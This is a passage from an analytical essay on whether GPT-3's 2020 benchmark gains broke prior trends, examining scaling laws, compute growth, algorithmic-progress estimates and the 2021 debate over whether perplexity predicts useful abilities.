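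A more serious weakness is that the method only finds exact copies. If someone has changed one word in every dozen, or translated or summarized the passage, the method counts the passage as clean. Leaked examples can then raise the clean set's score, so the comparison underestimates how much leakage raises scores. This is probably a smaller problem for LAMBADA than for question-answering tests, because people usually copy novels word for word, while the same question and answer can appear online in many wordings.

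## What experiments with models of different sizes predicted

Four months before GPT-3, OpenAI published a curve, based on experiments with smaller models, that predicts loss from training compute. GPT-3's loss was close to that curve. Its performance was therefore about what was expected for its compute, even though its Penn Treebank score came up to three years earlier than the trend over time predicted.

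### The power law of January 2020

Models that set successive benchmark records differ in design, training text and compute. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers train models of different sizes with the same design and training text. They fit a curve to the losses, then train a much larger model to see whether its loss falls on the curve.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) with Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary. They trained the models on up to 23 billion tokens of WebText2, an enlarged version of GPT-2's training set, and tracked each model's loss on held-out text. A small model does best with little compute, but its loss levels off as compute grows, and larger models overtake it. Each point on the curve is the lowest loss that any model reaches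 with a given amount of compute.

On logarithmic axes, these points lay on a nearly straight line, which means that loss follows a power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$L$ is the loss per token in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. $C$ is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for one day.

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Going from 10 to 100 petaflop/s-days, for example, lowers the loss from 2.37 to 2.11 nats and the perplexity per token from 10.7 to 8.3. Halving the loss would take about a million ($2^{20}$) times more compute.

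Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095. The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a network with 48 narrower layers, the shape used in GPT-2.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also tested its models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages. As the models grew, the loss on each of these fell along with the loss on WebText2, and the gap between the two stayed roughly constant. This gives some reason to expect similar curves on benchmarks the models never trained on.

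The line had to bend eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws for compute and for training text contradict each other at large scales, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the amount of text allows. The two laws cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the crossing point could be ten times lower or higher. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is within that range, so the compute law could easily have failed at a smaller scale than GPT-3's.

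### GPT-3 as a test of the curve

Brown and colleagues trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens each, partly to test this law. They added six tiny models to the chart, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. They found that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure".

The training settings in the January paper imply about 14 petaflop/s-days for a full run of its largest model, so GPT-3 used roughly 270 times as much. The formula for the GPT-3 family, which Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, restate in a slightly different form, is

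$$L(C) = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

The table compares the two formulas.

| Compute in petaflop/s-days | Loss by the January 2020 formula | Loss by the GPT-3 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 1.84 |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.76 | 1.73 |

Only the middle column is a prediction, because the last column describes results that OpenAI already had. The two columns agree to within 2% at GPT-3's compute. Some of that agreement is luck, because the two teams used different held-out text and the GPT-3 models had a longer context. The slopes are a better comparison, and they are also close. Ten times more compute cuts the loss by 10.9% in one formula and 10.5% in the other.

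The January paper also contains a cruder fit that doesn't correct for inefficient training settings. It would have predicted a loss of 1.61 for GPT-3, about 7% too low. But Kaplan and colleagues had said in advance to use the corrected fit for predictions.

GPT-3's loss was about 25% lower than GPT-2's. GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 on web text like its training data corresponds to a loss of 2.3 nats, and GPT-3's loss was 1.73 nats. The January formula predicts a 25% fall for roughly 300 times more compute, which is about how much more GPT-3 had. A well-known calculation by the writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, has the loss halving from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats. A real halving would have been a much larger fall than the formula predicts.

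### Extending GPT-2's four sizes on Penn Treebank

A cruder forecast was possible as early as February 2019, because Radford and colleagues had published scores for four sizes of GPT-2.

| Parameters | Penn Treebank perplexity | Loss in nats per word |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 65.85 | 4.19 |
| 345 million | 47.33 | 3.86 |
| 762 million | 40.31 | 3.70 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.76 | 3.58 |

The best-fitting power law through all four losses, with $N$ in millions of parameters, is $L = 5.566\,N^{-0.0611}$. For a model of GPT-3's size it gives

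$$L = 5.566 \times 175{,}000^{-0.0611} \approx 2.66, \qquad e^{2.66} \approx 14.3$$

A power law fitted to only the two largest models predicts a perplexity of 17.6 for GPT-3. GPT-3 scored 20.5, worse than both predictions. The first curve reaches 20.5 at 22 billion parameters, and the second at 57 billion.

The line was already flattening within the GPT-2 family. The exponent is 0.076 between the two smallest models, the same as in the January paper, but only 0.047 between the two largest. One likely reason is that Penn Treebank's heavy preprocessing left some of the text unpredictable for any model, so part of the loss can't be removed.

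A forecaster could allow for this by adding a constant floor to the formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

A curve with a floor, fitted to the same four GPT-2 scores, predicts a perplexity of about 24 to 26 at 175 billion parameters, with the floor between 21 and 24. GPT-3's perplexity was lower than even the fitted floor. Four scores are too few to locate a floor, so a forecast from them should have ranged from about 14 to 26.

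Besides being larger than GPT-2, GPT-3 had more varied training text and twice as much context. Both changes probably helped, so a model of GPT-3's size trained exactly like GPT-2 would probably have scored somewhat worse than 20.5.

Still, GPT-3's score of 20.5 is near the middle of the range. The logarithmic trend in records from 2014 to 2017 predicted 32.0 for May 2020, so GPT-3 looks almost three years early on that chart. A forecaster who knew the model's size would have had no reason to expect a score as high as 32.

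### Both families on the same new text

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) provides the best outside check. It introduced a large collection of text, also called the Pile, built by the research group EleutherAI, and tested all four GPT-2 models and the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to customers. The tests measured bits per byte, which doesn't depend on tokenization. GPT-2's scores ran from 1.225 for the smallest model to 1.047 for the largest, and GPT-3's from 0.963 to 0.718.

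The Pile draws on 22 sources, so the Penn Treebank exercise can be repeated on many kinds of text. The table compares the largest GPT-3 model's score with a power law fitted to the scores of GPT-2's four sizes and extended to 175 billion parameters.

| Text | Largest GPT-2 | Predicted at 175 billion | Largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 0.936 | 0.700 | 0.707 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 0.917 | 0.639 | 0.624 |
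| Books | 1.029 | 0.773 | 0.705 |
| Abstracts of medical papers | 0.781 | 0.536 | 0.620 |
| European Parliament, many languages | 1.765 | 1.06 | 0.752 |
| Whole Pile | 1.047 | 0.786 | 0.718 |

The predictions are within about 2% of GPT-3's scores on web pages, the text most like GPT-2's training data. GPT-3 did far better than predicted on some other kinds of text, probably because of what it was trained on. For example, about 7% of its training text was in languages other than English, which OpenAI had filtered out of GPT-2's. GPT-3 did much worse than predicted on medical abstracts.

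Some of the test pages may have been in GPT-3's training data, which also came from Common Crawl and Reddit links. That could have lowered its scores on the first two rows.

Gao and colleagues concluded that there was a clear scaling law "without diminishing returns". In their fit, the score falls by 0.167 bits per byte for every tenfold increase in parameters. But OpenAI hadn't disclosed the sizes of the models it sold, so Gao and colleagues assumed sizes of 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters.

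EleutherAI estimated the sizes by running the same models on several benchmarks and comparing the results with those in the GPT-3 paper. The closest matches were models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI called this evidence suggestive rather than ironclad, but the results were close on every benchmark it compared.

With these sizes, the gain for each tenfold increase in parameters shrinks from 0.16 bits per byte between the two smallest models to 0.10 between the middle two and 0.06 between the two largest. The smallest GPT-3 model also does better than the largest GPT-2 model (0.963 bits per byte against 1.047) with less than a quarter of the parameters, so the two families don't fall on a single line when bits per byte are plotted against size. The GPT-3 models start well ahead of GPT-2's line but improve more slowly, and on web pages they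 happen to meet it at 175 billion parameters.

This makes the close predictions on web pages less impressive than they look. It doesn't contradict the law for compute, because that law describes the best result for each compute budget, and not all the GPT-3 models were trained to get the best result for theirs. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* warns against extrapolating the models' scores by size because they were all trained on 300 billion tokens, an inefficiently large amount under the January laws. Zero-shot accuracy on LAMBADA flattened with size in the same way.

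### What a forecaster could have known

Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 as the last of three steps: the GPT-2 paper showed fairly regular improvement over about one order of magnitude in model size, the January paper confirmed the trend much more rigorously, and GPT-3 extended it by two more orders of magnitude. A forecaster therefore had the curve for compute four months before GPT-3, and the data for a rough version fifteen months before.

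No comparable prediction existed for GPT-2. The closest substitute is a power law fitted to its three smaller models, which predicts a Penn Treebank perplexity of 33.5 for the largest. That model scored 35.76, slightly worse than predicted, so the last increase in size brought no jump in performance. The GPT-2 models were therefore consistent with one another, but OpenAI published all four scores on the same day, so nobody outside the company could have used the smaller models to forecast the largest one's score.

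Power laws for language models existed before GPT-2. Kaplan and colleagues cite work from 2001 on performance and the amount of data, and a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu that also covered model size. Hestness and colleagues found that training text should grow faster than the model, while Kaplan and colleagues found that it should grow more slowly. In 2018, a reader of the earlier work could have expected steady gains from scale, but would have had trouble predicting a score for GPT-2.

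Even with the curve available, many people doubted it would hold. Gwern had thought the models released between GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed the curves starting to bend, and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. He knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's result quantitatively. By his account, researchers were saying half a year later that they had expected it all along and that it followed from simple extrapolation.

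The extrapolation was simple and it worked, but it covered a 270-fold increase in compute, and "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had warned that the trend might break down near GPT-3's scale. A careful reader in May 2020 would have been surprised that the trend held over such a large range.

The curve also takes compute as given, so it can't show whether a model trained with 3,640 petaflop/s-days arrived on schedule or years early.

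### The 2022 revision

Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) overturned the earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Based on experiments with over 400 models, it concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, so ten times more compute means roughly three times more of each. The researchers tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much text. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. It was trained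 on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 2 for GPT-3.

The revised law, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) sets it out in an attempt to replicate the result, has separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is a floor on the loss, a term the 2020 law lacked. Henighan and colleagues had found such floors for images and video, but couldn't measure one for language, even with GPT-3's results.

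With the constants originally published for the revised law, GPT-3's limited training text adds about 0.25 nats to its loss, while its limited size adds only 0.06. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion training tokens would have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. The exact saving depends on the constants, but GPT-3 was clearly too large for the amount of text it trained on.

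This also fits the slowdown in the Pile scores. Every GPT-3 model trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the shortage of text held back the largest ones most.

The 2022 revision therefore weakens the case that GPT-3 broke the trend for compute. GPT-3 matched the best curve known in 2020, but it did somewhat worse than the better 2022 curve predicts for its compute.

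## What studies of many models find once compute is counted

GPT-3's loss in May 2020 was about what would be expected from its training compute. Developers of language models had been raising compute extremely fast since late 2018, and GPT-3's compute was in line with that growth. It was roughly one to three years ahead of the slower trend in compute across AI. A statistical study of about 230 language models attributes over 90% of the progress from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 and GPT-3 to larger models and more training text.

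### Growth in compute and model size

Brown and colleagues estimated the training compute of GPT-3 and several earlier models from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For every training token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes four more operations, for a total of six. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = $3.14\times 10^{23}$ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

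| First posted | Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT-Large | 355 million | 250 billion | 6.2 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | – | about 14 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2 trillion | 49 |
| October 2019 | T5-11B | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 382 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3,640 |

The GPT-3 paper doesn't give GPT-2's compute, so the table uses the compute for a model of the same size in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. T5-11B, a Google model, uses only half its parameters for each token, so it needs three operations per parameter instead of six.

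GPT-2 used only a little over twice as much compute as BERT-Large, which had come out four months earlier. The steepest rise came in the eight months after GPT-2, when the highest compute figure in the table went from 14 to 382.

From BERT-Large to T5-11B, training compute grew 62-fold in a year, doubling every 2.1 months. From T5-11B to GPT-3, it grew 9.5-fold in seven months, doubling every 2.2 months. Extending the trend from BERT-Large to T5-11B would have predicted, to within two weeks, when a model would use as much compute as GPT-3. But that trend is based on only two models, and the table leaves out others, such as Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG. It also couldn't have lasted, because compute would have had to grow more than 50-fold every year.

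Studies covering longer periods find slower growth in training compute. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone AI systems. Compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months after that. They also found a separate group of very large systems, beginning with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled every 9.9 months. They first chose the members of this group by intuition and say the data allow other interpretations. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI had found a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months in a 2018 analysis of 15 systems.

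The next table shows how many years ahead of the earlier trend GPT-3's compute was, with the trend extended from T5-11B or from BERT-Large. The figures come from applying the AI Impacts formula to the logarithm of compute.

| Trend | Doubling time | Years ahead, from T5-11B | Years ahead, from BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large to T5-11B | 2.1 months | 0.0 | – |
| AI systems, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 0.3 | 1.0 |
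| AI systems except the very large, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Very large AI systems, 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.1 | 6.0 |

Starting from BERT-Large counts the whole rise since late 2018 as a departure from trend, while starting from T5-11B counts only the last step. The 2.7 years in the third row is close to GPT-3's 2.8-year lead in log perplexity on Penn Treebank. The match is partly luck, since the Penn Treebank trend comes from LSTMs trained on a tiny dataset, but it shows that extra compute of this size could plausibly explain why GPT-3 reached its score early.

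The two slower rates come from data that run to 2022. A forecaster in May 2020 would probably have used the 3.4-month doubling time instead, and GPT-3's compute was between four months and a year ahead of that trend.

GPT-3's compute stands out less when compared with that of the largest AI systems of any kind. Sevilla and colleagues cite an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program another company built in 2017. If the compute record for all of AI had doubled every 9.9 months after AlphaGo Zero, it would have grown almost ninefold by May 2020. AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to very large systems, and GPT-3 came about half a year earlier than that line predicts.

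Model size jumped more clearly than compute did. Brown and colleagues report that the largest Transformer language models grew from 100 million parameters in OpenAI's first GPT, in June 2018, to 17 billion in Turing-NLG, in February 2020. That is a doubling about every 2.7 months. GPT-3 came three and a half months later and was ten times larger than Turing-NLG, which put it five or six months ahead of this trend. It was not ahead of the recent trend in compute because OpenAI trained it on relatively little text. T5-11B was trained on more than three times as many tokens, with a sixteenth of the parameters.

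Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, found that language models grew by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018, then by another five by 2022. The average doubling time fell from about three years to about three months. At the pre-2018 rate, going from 100 million to 175 billion parameters would have taken over 30 years instead of two. By this measure, GPT-3 was almost 30 years early and GPT-2 about 11, so both would count as moderate breaks in model size.

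These leads are weak evidence of a sudden jump, because an average over seven decades is a poor guide to the years just before GPT-2. An earlier study by Sevilla's group found that the growth of language models sped up between 2016 and 2018, to a doubling every four to eight months. GPT-2 and GPT-3 therefore came after this faster growth had begun.

GPT-3's size may also have influenced later models. Villalobos and colleagues found that many language models since 2020 have fewer than 20 billion parameters and many have more than 70 billion, but few are in between. One explanation they favor is that researchers who wanted to beat GPT-3 mostly tried still larger models. Another is that going beyond 20 billion parameters requires different ways of splitting the work among processors, which makes medium-sized models poor value. They aren't confident that these are the main causes.

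### Jumps in spending and jumps in technology

Forecasters disagree about whether a score should count as a break if a developer got it by spending more money. The dispute comes up in the comments on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong that finds a big discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. The post offers a guess that about 10% of technologies would have one large and robust enough for AI Impacts' standard, but raises this to 30% for AI, perhaps because GPT-3 "was maybe a discontinuity for language models".

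One commenter replied that GPT-3 was almost a central example of continuous progress, at least in perplexity. OpenAI had found a scaling law, tested it on a much larger model and found that it still held.

A second commenter thought the verdict should depend on how far GPT-3 had lowered the record perplexity on large collections of internet text, and on how long it had taken to train. The commenter considered the scaling law's accuracy and the researchers' expectations irrelevant.

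The first commenter then distinguished technology from investment. If a developer gets a better score by spending more, and the score follows a known curve, any discontinuity is in the spending. Forecasters can study spending separately and judge how likely a sudden increase is. The commenter also predicted that GPT-3 was not a discontinuity in investment. The commenter thought there might have been one in language models in 2018 or 2019, but doubted even that.

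Another reply pointed out that several of AI Impacts' historical discontinuities also came from sudden investment. The first commenter accepted this and only wanted to distinguish the two kinds of jump.

The second commenter's standard is the right one for predicting when a given score will arrive. A score that comes two years early is early whatever caused it, and in spring 2020 outsiders could read about the scaling law but didn't know OpenAI's budget for GPT-3. The cause matters more for predicting the next jump, because outsiders can estimate the limits on budgets, while a new method could in principle bring a large gain at no extra cost.

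The compute figures partly support the first commenter's prediction. GPT-3's compute continued the growth of the preceding year and a half. But compute had grown 62-fold in the year after BERT-Large, when doubling every 5.7 months would have given less than a fivefold increase, so investment does seem to have jumped in 2018 and 2019.

Another commenter objected that OpenAI had spent more than other groups and built a much larger model sooner than expected. Barnett estimated this lead at about two years, which is within the range of most of the estimates above.

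A commenter in the LessWrong thread also estimated how large a jump in AI spending could be. A secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might cost a trillion dollars and finish after five years, while the largest AI projects at the time cost about $100 million. The increase would be a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, which is just under four years of growth at a doubling time of 3.4 months. The commenter therefore concluded that such a project wouldn't be a large, robust discontinuity under AI Impacts' method.

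The conclusion depends on the growth rate used. The same project would be 6.3 years ahead with a doubling time of 5.7 months and 11 years ahead with a doubling time of 9.9 months. AI Impacts would call an 11-year lead a moderate break. The commenter used the fastest of the three rates, which gives the smallest lead.

### Separating better methods from more compute

Record scores alone don't show how much of a gain came from better methods and how much from more compute or text. Ho and colleagues tried to separate these contributions by fitting one formula to the scores of many models.

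The study includes results for more than 400 models on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, taken from about 200 papers and its own tests of 25 models. About 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, had the required data on perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. The main analysis includes at most three models from each paper, because a team's variants of one design aren't independent evidence. This limit removed about 50 more models.

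They started from the 2022 scaling law and let both parameters and training text become more valuable each year:

$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{a t}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{b t}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $a$ and $b$ are the yearly rates at which methods improve. If $b$ is 0.69, the value of training text doubles every year, so a 2020 model trained on one billion tokens does as well, other things being equal, as a 2018 model trained on four billion. Ho and colleagues call the four billion tokens the 2020 model's effective data. Effective model size works the same way, and together they give effective compute.

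Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two rates of improvement add up. If effective model size doubles every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months:

$$\left(\frac{1}{24}+\frac{1}{12}\right)^{-1}=8$$

The formula has no floor on the loss, because the data were too noisy to estimate one. Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor doesn't change the doubling times in practice.

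They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing score. Their preferred version has separate constants $A$ and $B$ for each benchmark but the same rates of progress for all. It explained about 91% of the variation in the scores left out.

Ho and colleagues' main result is that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months. The text of their published paper gives 6.1 months for the preferred version, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, and 7.5 months across all versions, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. Their March 2024 preprint gave 8.4 months for the preferred version and a headline range of 5 to 14 months, so the published estimate is much less certain.

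Ho and colleagues found slower progress with a simpler check, which looked at how much compute later models needed to match the score of an earlier one, such as Megatron-LM. The compute needed halved every 11 to 17 months, which is within their wider interval.

Physical compute grew faster than methods improved. From 2014 to 2023, the eight-month estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while training compute grew about a millionfold. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the data shows an efficiency gain even half that large.

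Fifteen months passed between GPT-2 and GPT-3. With a halving time of eight months, better methods would have been equivalent to a slightly less than fourfold increase in compute, and with a halving time of 17 months, less than a twofold increase. OpenAI increased compute about 270-fold. The contribution of better methods was probably at the low end of this range, since GPT-3's design was almost the same as GPT-2's.

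### How much of GPT-2 and GPT-3 the formula attributes to scale

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the credit between scale and methods. They needed this technique because the benefit of improving one can depend on whether the other has already been improved.

Suppose more compute alone lowers the loss from 4.0 to 3.0, better methods alone lower it to 3.5, and both together lower it to 2.8. If compute is added first, it gets credit for 1.0 of the improvement and methods get 0.2. If methods are added first, they get 0.5 and compute gets 0.7. The Shapley value averages each factor's credit over both orders, so compute gets 0.85 of the total improvement of 1.2, or 71%, and methods get 29%.

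| Starting model | Final model | Larger model | More text | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-2 | 48% | 20% | 33% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-2 | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

The 2018 Transformer is the model with adaptive inputs that set the WikiText-103 record five months before GPT-2. Scale accounted for 95% of the improvement from that model to GPT-2, and 93% of the improvement from that model to GPT-3. The table has no column for better use of parameters because its share was almost always zero.

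However, the formula estimates the contribution of better methods from publication date alone, so every model from February 2019 gets the same efficiency bonus. GPT-2 came out only five months after the 2018 Transformer, and average progress over five months is small, so the share for methods was almost certain to be small too. If GPT-2 had used an unusually good method, the benefit would have appeared as a gap between its real score and the formula's prediction, not in the last column.

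The shares are also rough, and Ho and colleagues present them as illustrations based on single best estimates. Their table dates GPT-3 to 2021, although it appeared in May 2020. If they used the later date in the calculation, they slightly overstated the role of better methods in GPT-3. The shares also don't separate the effect of better training text from that of methods that learn more from the same text. This matters for GPT-2 because OpenAI selected its training pages using Reddit users' ratings.

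The attribution shows that the growth in model size and training text was large enough to account for nearly all the expected improvement. This result and GPT-3's position on OpenAI's compute curve make it unlikely that a hidden breakthrough in method explains GPT-3's early scores.

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the best candidate for a jump in technology. Ho and colleagues added a term for it to their formula and compared 103 Transformers with 127 other models. Switching to a Transformer improved performance about as much as using 9.6 times the compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That equals nearly two years of improvement in methods at the average rate of progress.

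The effects of spending and technology are harder to separate if the Transformer also made very large training runs more worthwhile, as Ho and colleagues suggest. Part of the improvement they attribute to scale would then depend on the Transformer, and OpenAI's spending on GPT-3 may have paid off only because of that 2017 invention. A forecaster watching for new methods in 2020 would have missed GPT-3. Predicting it in 2017 would have required guessing how much money developers would put into the new design.

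### Changes of pace from year to year

Ho and colleagues also tested whether methods began improving faster at some point. They gave the formula one rate of progress before the start of a chosen year and another after it, and repeated this for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before. For the other years, including 2019 and 2020, the later rate was only slightly higher.

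The difference around 2017 might reflect the Transformer, but few usable models date from before that year, so the earlier rate is hard to estimate. The results for 2019 and 2020 give no sign that GPT-2 or GPT-3 started a period of much faster progress in methods, though the test has too little statistical power to rule out a moderate change.

Compute changed more sharply than methods did. Ho and colleagues sketch the growth of effective compute since 2014, with a fairly steady contribution from better methods and a contribution from physical compute that speeds up abruptly around 2018 and 2019, then returns to its earlier rate of growth. They connect the speedup with developers' greater emphasis on scale, especially after GPT-2.

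The sketch fits the figures for individual models fairly well, although GPT-3 extends the period of steep growth into 2020. Growth then slowed. Gopher, which appeared 18 months after GPT-3, in December 2021, used about twice as much compute, whereas a doubling time of 5.7 months would have given a ninefold increase. One slow successor doesn't establish a trend, but we would expect a pause if OpenAI had bought more compute than the rest of the field could immediately match.

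None of this can measure a sudden improvement in methods within a single year. The formula assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate, so it spreads a sudden gain over the whole period. Allowing the rate to change at a chosen date helps only if there are enough good data from before and after that date. Developers have also tended to introduce better methods and larger models together, so it is hard to tell which lowered the loss.

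The estimates are very uncertain over short periods. The results are compatible with the compute needed for a given score halving every 2 months or every 22 months. Over one year, that would be a reduction by a factor of 64 or by a factor of only 1.5. With a range that wide, a real jump in methods in 2019 could easily go undetected.

Ho and colleagues recommend controlled experiments to measure the effects of individual innovations. These experiments would have to be large, because a method's value can depend on scale. LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers in small models, and the savings from the 2022 scaling law depend on how much compute a developer has. A single yearly rate, estimated mostly from models far smaller than GPT-3, may therefore overstate or understate the contribution of better methods at GPT-3's size.

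## Whether perplexity captured the change that mattered

The fall in perplexity was a poor guide to which tasks GPT-3 could do. On three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 answered 80% of problems correctly, while a model with 6.7 billion parameters answered less than 1% correctly. But few tasks improved this abruptly with model size. GPT-3's average score across many tasks was close to the trend from smaller models, and curves fitted to the GPT-3 models later predicted the average score of a model three times as large.

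### The 2021 dispute over the metric

Barnett posted his Penn Treebank chart during a debate about how abruptly AI will change the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, expected large jumps with little warning. Paul Christiano, who had been at OpenAI while it pursued this line of work, expected trends to show most changes in advance.

Gwern Branwen replied to Barnett that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank. He wrote that OpenAI might well have moved the record forward by two years, but nobody would care about such a small change in a hard-to-interpret number unless they had seen its consequences. At 5.6 characters per word, GPT-2's score is about 0.92 bits per character and GPT-3's is about 0.78. Gwern argued that a forecaster could not have inferred from a drop from 0.90 to 0.80 that the first model was largely useless and the second was useful.

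He thought perplexity looked smooth because it averages over hundreds or thousands of skills. Each skill may improve suddenly and then level off, but at different times, so the average changes gradually. He listed questions that a perplexity chart can't answer, such as when a model will be able to break into computers, at what size few-shot learning will appear, and how low perplexity must go to support a company worth billions.

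Yudkowsky made a more general version of the argument in a dialogue with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), who held that a slightly worse AI will precede any extremely powerful one. Yudkowsky accepted that people can always find a precursor afterwards, but denied that it must have had a proportionate effect. His example was the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as their successful airplane. He expected people to look back on GPT-3 as another obvious precursor that hadn't crossed the threshold for transforming society.

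Christiano answered that he was happy to use trends to predict benchmark scores, the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. If critics thought these were the wrong measures, they could propose others. He also saw GPT-3 as a success for trend-based forecasting, because the scaling trends had continued when pessimists expected them to break. He expects usefulness to improve steadily because developers will be trying to make AI useful, an argument Yudkowsky quotes and disputes in their dialogue. Evolution, by contrast, wasn't trying to produce animals that could build power plants, so the sudden leap from chimpanzees to humans may be a poor guide to AI progress.

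Barnett expected sharp breaks in the relationship between perplexity and task scores to be rare, though he granted that arithmetic might show one. He pointed to a paper on a Google chatbot in which human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. He suggested that critics who expected jumps could pick a measure like that one and bet on a jump in advance. Yudkowsky found this difficult because he thought the important milestones, such as GPT-3 becoming useful without retraining, were much easier to recognize afterwards than to define beforehand.

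Both sides accepted that perplexity had fallen fairly smoothly, but they disagreed about whether a smooth measure can predict the abilities people care about. One participant gave the example of revenue. If GPT-3 was the first language model to sell well, a chart of sales would stay at zero for years before rising, and a forecaster could predict the rise from Penn Treebank results only by knowing beforehand how low perplexity had to fall before customers would pay. Barnett replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue, and that sales would probably grow smoothly from there.

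Another participant compared perplexity to the number of transistors on a chip. People couldn't use the transistor trend to predict when the iPhone would appear, but it gave them good reason to expect that computing would keep changing a great deal. The comparison seems fair to both sides, since a trend can be evidence of further progress without showing what kind.

### Arithmetic by model size

GPT-3's test results show how much the link between scale and ability varies by task. Brown and colleagues gave each model 2,000 random problems of each arithmetic type, with 50 worked examples in the prompt. They also tested whether models could recover a word with a random symbol or space between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The table's last column shows results on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

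| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Removing symbols | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 0.1% | 7.0% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 0.3% | 16.3% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 2.2% | 26.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 4.2% | 32.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 6.6% | 42.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 11.0% | 51.6% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
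| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

TriviaQA scores rise steadily, and extending their trend would have overestimated GPT-3's score. On three-digit addition, the scores of the six smallest models give almost no indication of how larger models would do. A straight line from the first of these scores to the sixth, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches 1.5% at 175 billion parameters. Assuming exponential growth instead gives about 4%. GPT-3 scored twenty times the higher estimate.

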